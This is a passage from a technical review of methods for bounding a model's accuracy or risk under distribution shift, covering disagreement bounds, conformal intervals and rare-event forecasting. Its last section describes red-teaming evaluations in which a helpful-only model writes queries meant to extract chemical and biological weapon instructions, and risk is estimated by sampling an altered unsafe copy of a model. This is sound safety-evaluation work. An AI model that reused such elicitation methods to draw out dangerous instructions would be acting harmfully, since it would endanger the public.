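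The advantage of using class proportions extends beyond radar. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 label-free measures on image classifiers. The best ones generally combined confidence with how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes. However, the study scored each measure on how closely it tracked accuracy across test sets, and a measure can do that well while always overestimating accuracy. The study also warns that the combined measures may be less reliable when some classes are very rare, as dangerous cases usually are.

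### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train a second model on the same data and count how often the two disagree on new inputs. Where they disagree, at least one must be wrong. But models with the same training data and design tend to make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini noted the same problem in separately written programs. Suppose each of two classifiers is wrong on 10% of images, and on 8% they give the same wrong answer. They disagree on at most 4% of images, so using the disagreement rate as an estimate of either model's error rate would underestimate it by more than half.

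In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second model, called a critic, to agree with the component on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The critic's answers on the new data are a pessimistic guess at the correct ones.

### Deriving the disagreement bound

Let e_old and e_new be the component's error rates on old and new data. For any other classifier c, let d_old(c) and d_new(c) be the shares of old and new inputs on which it disagrees with the component. If c always gave the correct answer, these shares would be the error rates themselves. The following is therefore true by definition:

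e_new = e_old + [d_new(truth) − d_old(truth)]

Testers can measure e_old, but they can't measure the part in brackets without new labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the corresponding difference for the critic, on the assumption that

d_new(truth) − d_old(truth) ≤ d_new(critic) − d_old(critic)

All the quantities that remain can be counted on test cases held back from the critic's training. The theorem is that, if the assumption holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ

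e_new ≤ e_old + [d_new(critic) − d_old(critic)] + √((4/n_old + 1/n_new) × ln(1/δ) / 2)

where the error and disagreement rates on the right are now the measured ones, and n_old and n_new are the numbers of test cases. The last term allows for chance in these measurements and comes from Hoeffding's inequality. An old case can add one error to the total, or subtract one disagreement, or do neither. A new case can only add a disagreement or not. The old cases therefore have twice the range, and the inequality squares it, which produces the 4.

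With 1,000 labelled old cases, 1,000 unlabelled new ones and a permitted failure rate δ of 1%, the sample term is 0.107. Suppose a component has a 5% error on old data, and its critic disagrees with it on 3% of old inputs and 15% of new ones. The upper bound on its new error is then 5 + (15 − 3) + 10.7, or about 28%. Ten times as many old labelled cases would reduce the sample term to 0.057, while ten times as many new unlabelled cases would reduce it only to 0.097.

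### What the critic has to be able to do

The assumption won't always hold, because the correct answers in the new conditions could in principle be the opposite of everything the component predicts. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is unrealistic, because nobody chooses the correct answers to make a particular component fail. If every fairly simple rule that fits the old data implies a low error on the new data, they think it more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complicated.

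This reasoning is sensible, but it is not independent evidence that the bound holds. As they point out, the assumption is equivalent to the bound apart from the allowance for sampling, so anyone who doubts the bound for a new city has the same reason to doubt the assumption.

The critics are linear functions of either the component's internal features or its logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. Using features allows a wider range of critics, which leads to more disagreement and a looser bound. Either way, the critic receives only information that the component has already extracted. If a network's features for a pedestrian in dark clothing are the same as for an empty road, a critic that agrees with the network about empty roads must also classify the scene with the pedestrian as empty. The bound still holds if the critic disagrees with the network enough on other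 inputs, but it doesn't specifically protect against errors on things the component can't represent.

### Results on 11 image datasets

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 datasets of objects, satellite images and tissue samples, with several training methods. In the table, the mean error is the average distance between predicted and actual accuracy. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted. The last two columns give results for networks trained with a domain-adversarial method, which makes their features for old and new inputs hard to tell apart.

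| Method | Mean error | Coverage | Mean error, adversarial training | Coverage, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12% | 0.108 | 2% |
| Difference of confidences | 0.105 | 17% | 0.109 | 2% |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30% | 0.084 | 18% |
| Optimal transport | 0.069 | 26% | 0.081 | 18% |
| Disagreement bound, features | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 | 100% |
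| Disagreement bound, logits | 0.150 | 98.9% | 0.094 | 75% |
| Disagreement bound, logits, no sample term | 0.083 | 76% | 0.064 | 42% |

The methods at the top produce estimates, so 99% coverage is not a reasonable expectation. But an estimate that is too high as often as it is too low would have about 50% coverage. Thresholded confidence has 30%, so it usually overestimates the component's accuracy. The overestimates were also larger where the true accuracy was lower, which is where a warning matters most.

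Rosenfeld and Garg tried to repair the estimates by adding a safety margin, which they learned from all but one of the datasets and tested on the one left out. The margins fell somewhat short of the intended coverage and made the estimates less accurate than the disagreement bound. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) goes further and trains a separate evaluator to predict accuracy from the differences between training and new data.

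Domain-adversarial training undermines the critic by making the features of old and new inputs look alike. A critic that agrees with the component on the old inputs can then hardly disagree with it on the new ones, so the bound comes out low whether or not the component is accurate. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from the assumption, and coverage on logits did fall to 75%. An assessor therefore has to know how a component was trained before relying on this bound.

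The 98.9% coverage is also uncertain. It matches 89 successes in 90 cases. Even if those cases were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than this bound implies because the cases all come from the same 11 datasets.

Without the sample term, coverage drops to 76%. Many of the extra failures probably come from ordinary sampling error, which the term is meant to cover. In others, the true labels may have disagreed with the component more than the critic did, and the sample term was large enough to make up the difference. A much larger test set would shrink the term, and the bound would then fail in these cases even with the term included.

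### A fault in the critic's training

Maximizing the number of disagreements directly is not a workable way to train a critic, because small changes to the critic usually leave that number unchanged, so training minimizes a smooth loss instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that the loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two classes.

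A critic maximizes d_new − d_old by disagreeing with the component wherever new inputs are more common than old ones. If one type of image makes up 6% of the old data and 10% of the new data, disagreeing on all of it adds four percentage points to the difference. The earlier loss, however, pushes the score of the component's answer below the average of the other scores, although disagreement only requires one other score to be higher. With K classes, the critic therefore disagrees only where new inputs are at least 2 − 2/K times as common as old ones, or 1.8 times for ten classes. The images in the example are only about 1.7 times as common in the new data, so a ten-class critic agrees with the component on them and the bound is four percentage points too low.

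Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss for new inputs:

−log(1 − q)

Here q is the probability the critic gives to the component's answer. This loss mirrors the usual loss for agreement, −log q, and doesn't depend on how the critic divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

Their proof that a critic minimizing this loss also maximizes the true difference has a gap. For the images in the example, the loss is lowest when q is 0.375. If the critic gives most of the remaining 0.625 to one other class, it disagrees with the component, as it should. If it gives the nine other classes about 0.07 each, the loss is the same, but the component's answer still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees. The gap comes from assuming that an answer is the critic's choice only when q is above one half, which is correct for two classes but not for ten. Minimizing the new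 loss can therefore produce the right critic but doesn't guarantee it, so the case for using this loss rests on the experiments.

Marchant and colleagues repeated the earlier tests with the original code on 130 combinations of a shift and a model. Their loss gave the larger disagreement in almost 80% of them. For networks with domain-adversarial training, the number of violated bounds fell from 13 to 6. They also deliberately altered some of the new images to make the bound fail. With half of the images altered, their loss gave a larger disagreement than two competing losses in every case.

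### Small permitted failure rates

Rosenfeld and Garg reported that, without domain-adversarial training, the bound failed no more often than the permitted rate, δ, across a range of values of δ. In tests by Marchant and colleagues, the new loss brought the failure rate closer to δ for most values. But with either loss, the bound failed more often than permitted when δ was small. Safety decisions need a small δ. For example, if a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the assessor needs a bound that fails at most 1% of the time.

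A likely reason is that δ covers only sampling error. With 1,000 cases each from the original and new conditions, lowering δ from 10% to 1% raises the sample term from 0.076 to 0.107, and to 0.131 at a δ of 0.1%. Suppose that in 3% of shifts, the model's disagreement with the true labels rises by 20 percentage points more than its disagreement with the critic. The bound then fails for about 3% of shifts at any of these values of δ. Asking for 99.9% confidence therefore widens the bound but hardly makes it less likely to fail.

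A better critic therefore helps more than a smaller δ, but researchers disagree about what "better" means. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) argue that critics are too pessimistic about new inputs that resemble old ones. They train another classifier to distinguish new inputs from old, and reduce the critic's reward for disagreeing on inputs that this classifier can't identify as new. The method also assumes that, where old and new inputs overlap, the component errs no more often on the new data.

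On mostly the same image datasets, plus one of online comments, this cut the mean error of the logit bound from 0.153 to 0.119 for networks without domain-adversarial training. Coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. Mishra and Liu describe this loss of coverage as modest, and it may be for choosing between models. For a release decision, the smaller error does not justify the loss, because a bound that was permitted to fail 1% of the time failed 6.6% of the time. Marchant and colleagues worry that the critic may make the opposite error in the same region and disagree too little. A cautious assessor should share their concern, because a critic that disagrees too much only makes the bound looser.

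### When the correct answers change as well

All the versions tested so far assume that the same rule gives the correct answers in the old and new conditions. Mishra and Liu also state a more general bound without this assumption. It adds a term, λ, the lowest total of old and new error that any single classifier of the chosen type could achieve. Suppose a new treatment reverses the outcome for a group that makes up 8% of patients both before and after it is introduced. No single classifier can be right about those patients in both periods, so λ is at least 0.08.

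Nobody can estimate λ without new labels, and recent bounds still include it. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proves that the old and new errors differ by at most a measure of how the inputs have changed, plus λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a classical bound that sums the component's training error, the change in inputs and λ. By using a different training objective, the paper drops the training error from that sum but keeps the other two terms. This is a real improvement when even the best available classifier makes many mistakes.

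Mishra and Liu set λ to zero in practice, as Rosenfeld and Garg do implicitly. Whether this is reasonable depends on the task. In pedestrian detection, the same image would get the same label in two different cities, because people look much the same in both. Predicting which patients will deteriorate is different, because the outcome depends on how the hospital treats them. Nobody can tell from the unlabelled data whether λ is small, so someone who knows the hospital has to make the case that it is.

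### What 200 labels can replace

If an assessor can label even a small random sample from the new conditions, most of these assumptions are unnecessary. With 200 labelled cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.107 at 99% confidence, the same as the disagreement bound's sample term with 1,000 old and 1,000 new cases. This bound needs no critic and holds no matter how the correct answers have changed. The exact binomial bound is tighter. If the component gets 20 of the 200 cases wrong, the upper limit on its error is about 16%, six points above the measured 10%.

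Unlabelled data can supplement a small labelled sample or replace one. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops methods for estimating a classifier's true and false positive rates from both kinds of data, including under covariate shift. The disagreement bound is more useful when labels will arrive too late for the decision, as with patients whose outcomes take months. Once the labels arrive, the assessor should compare the measured error with the bound, because an error clearly above it shows that the critic's assumption was wrong for that hospital.

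## Learned intervals around an accuracy forecast

Average confidence and similar measures forecast a component's accuracy from unlabelled data, but without a margin of error. A forecaster can learn that margin by comparing earlier forecasts with the accuracy that followed each one. These records can come from simulated shifts, which are easy to produce, or from the few real deployments available.

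### A model that predicts the forecast's error

Elder and colleagues at IBM Research used the simulated approach. They knew of no earlier method that put bounds on a performance prediction. Their method stacks three models. The base model is the component itself. In their tests, it was a logistic regression or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that classified rows of a table. A performance predictor scores each unlabelled row and averages the scores to forecast the base model's accuracy. An uncertainty model then predicts how far this forecast will be from the true accuracy.

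They tried four performance predictors. The simplest sorts the test cases into bins by the base model's confidence and gives each new case the accuracy measured in its bin. The other three train a second model, or "meta-model", to predict which cases the base model gets wrong. One combines boosted decision trees with a logistic regression. Another uses ten random forests trained on different parts of the test data, and the last makes ten predictions with random parts of the meta-model switched off. In the last two, the spread of the ten predictions also gives a rough built-in measure of uncertainty.

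Elder and colleagues needed many examples of forecasts going wrong to train the uncertainty model, so they created them by resampling. For example, they might divide a set of loans by interest rate, train and test the base model on a mix with 10% high-rate loans, and then forecast its accuracy on a mix with 90%. They used 15 mixing ratios, from no shift to complete separation. A second simulation, used only for evaluation, imitates a group of customers appearing or disappearing. It picks a random row and removes the 50–70% of the data most similar or least similar to it.

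The uncertainty model uses general measurements as its inputs, because the raw columns differ between datasets. One example is the distance between the base model's confidence scores on the test data and on the new data. The most useful measurements came from classifiers trained to tell test rows from new rows, which is easier when the shift is larger.

Elder and colleagues balanced the interval's width against its coverage by applying the quantile loss to the size of the forecast's error. At a level α of 0.9, this loss penalizes each point by which the interval is too narrow nine times as much as each point by which it is too wide.

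### Results on fifteen datasets

The researchers used 15 public datasets, including ones on bank customers, network attacks and pulsars. To test on each dataset, they trained the uncertainty model on the other 14. They compared its intervals with constant-width intervals and with intervals based on the standard error of the averaged scores, a bootstrap (recalculating the average on random resamples), or the built-in measures of uncertainty. They scaled these baselines either by assuming normally distributed errors or by finding the scale that worked best on simulated shifts in the other datasets. The table gives the average cost (lower is better) for α from 0.5 to 0.95.

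| Interval | Mixing shift, binning | Mixing shift, boosted trees | Group shift, binning | Group shift, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error, normal scaling | 2.88 | 2.41 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| Bootstrap, normal scaling | 2.38 | 1.89 | 1.59 | 1.29 |
| Constant width, scaled on simulated shifts | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| Best baseline scaled on simulated shifts | 1.83 | 1.77 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
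| Uncertainty model | 1.46 | 1.33 | 1.08 | 0.97 |

Across all four predictors, the uncertainty model's cost was 20–26% lower than the best baseline's on the mixing shifts and 12–16% lower on the group shifts. The cost of 1.13 that Elder and colleagues' published table lists for a scaled bootstrap interval, which would be lower than the uncertainty model's 1.46, is almost certainly a misprint. Their appendix lists 2.13 for the same entry, which agrees with the neighbouring results.

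Much of the gain came from having examples of shift. Replacing the standard error with a constant width chosen on other datasets achieved just over half of the uncertainty model's total improvement on the mixing shifts, and about three quarters on the more realistic group shifts. A forecaster without time to build an uncertainty model could get a good part of the benefit by simulating shifts and recording how large the errors usually are.

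The evidence has some gaps for a safety decision. The paper reports costs but not how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. The highest α it tried was 0.95, but α should be 0.99 if a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as a false rejection. The model predicts the size of an error but not its direction. Label-free forecasts tend to be too high under shift, so the true accuracy may be above the lower end of a 90% interval only about 90% of the time instead of 95%. Elder and colleagues note that the model could predict signed errors instead.

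The simulations also change only the mix of inputs, so the training data for an uncertainty model built on them includes no case like the hospital whose new treatment changes the correct answers. The model's measurements would not reveal such a case either.

### Past deployments as data points

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, can replace the simulations with real experience. Its data points are usually single cases, such as patients. To bound a component's accuracy, the forecaster treats each past deployment as one data point and records its shortfall, the forecast accuracy minus the accuracy later observed. The forecaster sorts the n shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

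k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

The lower bound for a new deployment is its forecast minus this shortfall. If the deployments are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new deployment's shortfall is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among the others. The bound therefore holds with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) sets out this guarantee.

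With 19 deployments and a 95% bound, k is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the bound uses the largest shortfall. If that was 6 percentage points and the forecast for a new hospital is 94%, the lower bound is 88%. With 18 deployments, k is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no nineteenth shortfall. The permitted error can't be below 1/(n + 1), as *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels* (2026) points out, so a 99% bound needs at least 99 deployments.

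Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all the records the forecaster might have had. A forecaster whose 19 deployments all happened to go well gets a bound that is too high. If the deployments are independent draws, a bound from 19 of them has a one in twenty chance of an actual coverage below about 85%.

| | 95% lower bound | 99% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments needed to calculate it | 19 | 99 |
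| Actual coverage it might have, at 95% confidence | 85% or more | 97% or more |
| Forecasts without a miss needed to confirm its coverage, at 95% confidence | 59 | 299 |

The last row is the zero-failure rule, with a missed forecast as the failure.

The simple version subtracts the same shortfall from every forecast, however unfamiliar the new site. A forecaster can combine it with a learned width by dividing each past shortfall by the width an uncertainty model predicted for that deployment. If the largest of 19 ratios is 1.5 and the model predicts a width of 4 points for the new site, the bound is 6 points below the forecast. The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty model is poor, provided its training data excluded those 19 deployments.

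Other researchers have developed similar methods. *Making learning more transparent using conformalized performance prediction* (Holland, 2020) puts conformal intervals around a model's loss instead of its answers, though only for the loss on a single new example. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) forecasts a model's error in an entire new domain from its errors in past ones. It tests the method on models that predict how much money people would accept instead of a lottery ticket. Black-box algorithms beat standard economic models when the training and test data came from the same domain, but the economic models transferred better to new domains, so a ranking based on ordinary test accuracy would have picked the wrong model for a new population.

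Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, account for uncertainty in the past accuracies, which the simple version treats as known exactly. They start from a synthetic estimate, such as one based on a language model's imitation of survey respondents, and calculate an interval as if the data were real. They then widen the interval using the gaps between synthetic and real results on past tasks, with an allowance for sampling error in those gaps. In an example with 33 past tasks and a target of 85% coverage, the unwidened intervals were badly biased and missed the true values, while the widened ones contained them about as often as intended. The same approach would suit a label-free accuracy estimate, but 33 tasks can support a one-sided bound at 97% at most, which would not be enough for a 99% rule.

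### Why few organisations have enough deployments

A company that installs its component at one new hospital a month needs more than eight years to collect 99 deployments, and about 25 years to collect 299. Each deployment counts only if somebody recorded a forecast beforehand and labelled enough cases afterwards. By then the company will have retrained the component several times, and the errors in forecasts for old versions may differ from those for the current one. Companies also tend to start with enthusiastic, well-equipped hospitals and reach the difficult ones later, so early shortfalls are likely to be smaller than later ones.

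Dividing existing deployments into more data points adds little information about new deployments. A hundred months at one hospital, for example, all share its patients, equipment and staff. Reshuffling the same deployments doesn't help either. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) repeatedly assigns hospitals to different roles, such as training and testing, and notes that these assignments are not independent replications because they share hospitals.

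*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured the effect of calibrating on the wrong unit. It predicted how long jet engines would last, using many measurements from each engine. Calibrating on randomly chosen measurements instead of whole engines reduced the simplest conformal method's coverage on new engines from 96% to 90%, and from 90% to 78% in the remaining-life band with the lowest coverage. It also narrowed the intervals, which made the worse calibration look more precise.

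Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, treat whole environments as the exchangeable units. They set aside some environments for calibration, find the margin that would have covered, say, 90% of the cases in each, and then take a high quantile of those margins. The resulting interval for outputs carries a guarantee about an entire new environment, for example a 95% probability of covering at least 90% of the cases there. That guarantee again requires at least 19 environments in addition to those used for training. A variant that retrains the model with each environment left out in turn makes better use of the data when environments are few, but both versions can give wider intervals than necessary.

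### Intervals in unfamiliar conditions

The two most recent large tests of intervals under shift put the intervals around outputs, such as the strength of one piece of steel, rather than around a component's accuracy. In October 2026, Lawal and colleagues compared 12 ways of making 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. They tested each method on conditions like those in training, on a different mix of the same conditions, and on conditions with little or no precedent, which they called a "hard shift". In the hard-shift tests, for example, they predicted the strength of concrete more than 28 days old from younger samples, and a power plant's output in the hottest quarter of hours from cooler hours.

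In familiar conditions, the conformal methods' intervals contained the true value in at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. One cause was that decision trees give a constant prediction beyond the range of their training data. A tree-based method trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing kept its predicted heating load at 22.8 kWh per square metre for buildings with 40% glazing, where the true average was 25.4. The tree-based intervals at 40% glazing contained the true value only 2–4% of the time. A Gaussian process's stated uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. On a set of ship-engine data, its intervals covered every case but were twice as wide as the whole range of possible values.

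In November, *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) reported how reliable 90% conformal intervals for the tensile strength of steel were when different parts of the data were withheld.

| Withheld for testing | Coverage | Mean width (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole grades of steel | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families of steel | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole sources of measurements | 37.6% | 412 |

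On unseen sources, coverage fell 52.4 points short of the stated 90%, but the intervals were only 9% wider than in the random test, so someone looking at the widths would have had almost no warning. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine, where the coverage of five chronic kidney disease models fell by 57 to 76 points when applied to a second group of patients.

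A shift in the inputs doesn't always reduce coverage. Volkov and colleagues point out that if a model is off by exactly one unit on every input, an interval of one unit on each side remains correct wherever the inputs move. Coverage depends on whether the errors grow. In the engineering benchmark, the methods and datasets whose errors grew most also tended to lose the most coverage.

### From outputs to accuracy forecasts

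The coverage of output intervals is itself a measure of performance that someone could try to forecast, though these figures don't measure how often an interval for accuracy would fail. In the steel study, a forecaster with only the random test would have predicted 91.0% coverage, and the usual 95% interval for sampling error with 1,636 records is about ±1.4 points. Coverage on unseen sources was 53 points lower. The forecaster's interval would have been too narrow because it allowed for a new sample of records but not for a new source. An accuracy forecast calibrated on cases from old sites has the same fault.

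Volkov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 12 groups of data. Coverage was 90.6% on randomly withheld records and averaged 54.3% on two randomly withheld groups, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points between runs. Because the groups were all drawn in the same way, a method that treated each group as one data point could have given a valid bound, but 12 groups are too few for a 95% bound.

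Failures also take longer to show in accuracy forecasts, because each deployment yields only one hit or miss, whereas a batch of steel yields hundreds.

### Weighting the past

The forecaster can give more weight to past deployments that more closely resemble the new one. When only the mix of inputs has changed, the right weight is the importance weight. The forecaster can also choose weights in advance, for example by favouring recent data. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) tests a weighted method on Australian electricity use. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while the coverage of the weighted intervals stayed near it.

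Weighting reduces the amount of usable data. For weights w, the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose a company has 30 past deployments. Ten closely resemble the new site and get a weight of 1 each, and the other 20 get 0.1 each. The effective sample size is 12²/10.2, or about 14. The new deployment also has a weight of 1, which is 1/13 of the total, or 7.7%. Because this is more than 5%, the only 95% lower bound on accuracy is zero, although 30 equally weighted deployments would have been more than enough for a higher bound.

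The engineering benchmark had the same problem. When old and new conditions overlapped, the weighted method kept its average coverage at about 95%. But on a set of 768 simulated buildings, the effective sample size fell to 12 and the method gave no finite interval for 54% of cases. When Lawal and colleagues supplied the exact weights, which they knew because they had created the shift, the method failed to give a finite interval slightly more often. Better estimates of the weights would therefore not have solved the problem.

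### Wider sets from unlabelled data

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, choose the weights without assuming a particular kind of shift. Their method gives each possible label of an image a score, which is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to that label. The prediction set contains every label whose score is below a threshold calculated from the scores of the correct labels in old data. For a new image the correct label is unknown, but its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the possible labels. The method uses these limits to calculate how far coverage could fall, then reweights the old cases to minimize this potential loss. A second version replaces the limits with the scores of two labels, one drawn from the classifier's probabilities and one picked at random. This usually works better, but the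 true scores may not lie between the two.

The table shows results for the second version on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs corrupted with noise, blur or fog, in 1,000 categories. The target is 90% coverage, and each cell gives the actual coverage and the average number of labels per set.

| Severity | Ordinary sets | Reweighted sets | Sets if the new labels were known |
|---|---|---|---|
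| 1 | 78.7%, 2.7 labels | 94.8%, 29 labels | 89.8%, 11 labels |
| 3 | 58.7%, 3.3 labels | 93.5%, 123 labels | 89.9%, 80 labels |
| 5 | 29.8%, 3.3 labels | 84.0%, 266 labels | 89.7%, 339 labels |

Reweighting recovers most of the lost coverage, but at severity 1 the sets are nearly three times as large as they need to be. At severity 5 they still miss the target, and a set of 266 possible labels is too large for most people to act on. Correia and Louizos also warn that the method can make coverage worse if little has changed, so users should check for a shift first. Safety assessors have another reason for caution, because the method minimises a loss averaged over every coverage level from 0 to 100%, which can be small even when the loss at 99% is large.

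The method is hard to apply to accuracy itself. Accuracy at a new site can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the limits that help with a list of labels are almost uninformative. Elder and colleagues' uncertainty model uses distance more practically. It learns from simulations how much to widen an interval as the data move away, but it offers no guarantee.

### The cost of abstaining

When the old data contain too little information about the new conditions, a forecaster can decline to give a bound. Under hard shift, the weighted method in the engineering benchmark abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets where the new inputs lay entirely outside the old range. Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response, and that seems correct, since any finite interval there would have been a guess. But the method still gave intervals for 3% of the old concrete cases, about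 eight in each run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

Abstaining on an accuracy forecast leaves the decision open. The assessor can refuse the component, with all the consequences of a false rejection if it would have met its requirement, or pay for labels from the new site. Better use of unlabelled data does not avoid this choice. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves that a label-free method that is safe under every possible shift must sometimes give unnecessarily large prediction sets. The number of labels needed to find the right threshold grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving that error takes four times as many labels.

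Even a small labelled sample can make an existing record more useful. When Duchi and colleagues resized their prediction sets using limited information from the new environment, the sets became noticeably smaller.

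## Forecasting the worst event among very many uses

An interval for a component's average accuracy doesn't cover the worst event among very many uses. To plan for that event, a forecaster has to estimate the risk of the worst input the component will receive.

### Why a small test misses rare failures

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. The risk of an input is the probability that the model's answer to it is harmful. Let F(t) be the share of inputs whose risk is at most t. If the inputs are independent draws, the chance that at least one of n exceeds t has the same form as the chance of at least one failure in n uses:

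1 − F(t)ⁿ

Suppose one input in a million is of a type that gets a harmful answer more than half the time. Then F(0.5) is 0.999999.

| Inputs | Chance of meeting at least one of this type |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% |

A test of 1,000 inputs will almost certainly contain no examples of very rare failures, and ruling them out directly would take about three million tests without a failure. Forecasters can get more from a small test by measuring how probable a harmful answer was for each input, even if every answer they saw was harmless.

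### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test query and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and can take any value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. The share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, for high enough scores:

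ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest test scores. One query in n exceeds the score at which S is 1/n, so

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

(The paper mistakenly prints a minus sign before b.) Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries. The paper justifies the Gumbel assumption by a loose analogy with how a model's training error falls as computing power grows, so the main evidence for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

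The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of p by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a risk of one in a million, and the riskiest in a thousand has a risk of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of p then rises from −6 to −4, so the fraction is two thirds.

| Queries | Risk of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
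| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 100 million | 30% |

### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. They then computed the probability that each of four Claude models would respond with one particular harmful sentence. This computation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

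The tail fit, which fits a line to the top ten scores, had a mean absolute log error of 1.67. The log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an error of 2.37. These are base-10 logarithms, so the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 47 with the tail fit and 235 with the log-normal fit. When the published errors are averaged over deployment sizes, only the tail fit improves much with a larger test.

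| Test queries | Tail fit, log error | As a factor | Log-normal fit, log error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 105 | 2.41 | 256 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 50 | 2.40 | 251 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 43 | 2.35 | 223 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 22 | 2.33 | 212 |

How much an error of a factor of 47 matters depends on the size of the risk. Few decisions would change if a risk of one in a billion turned out to be one in 21 million, but many would if 0.1% turned out to be 4.7%. The errors also varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that share and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average.

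Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n answers is harmful. Small risks add up over many queries, so the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. The tail fit's forecasts for up to 500,000 queries, made from 1,000 test queries, were off by a factor of about 19, compared with 330 for the log-normal fit. But to test forecasts for more than 100,000 queries, they drew repeatedly from the same 100,000, so no rarer kind of query could appear.

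A model can phrase dangerous information in many ways, so the researchers ran a smaller test, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query and counting those that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that deployment would be no worse than the riskiest test query. Small errors were easier to achieve here because the risks were high enough to show up in a few hundred samples.

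These tests extrapolate about a thousandfold at most, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires extrapolating a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect this to need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems too optimistic, because any error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast with each further power of ten.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Estimating each query's risk by counting harmful answers takes many samples when such answers are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. Over 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

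To reduce the number of samples, they use importance sampling. They draw k answers x₁ to xₖ from an altered, unsafe copy of the model and correct for the alteration:

risk ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, P is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and Q is the copy's. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy does so half the time. In 500 samples, the original has a 5% chance of giving a harmful one. The copy gives about 250, and if each gets a weight of 1/5,000, the estimate is 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000.

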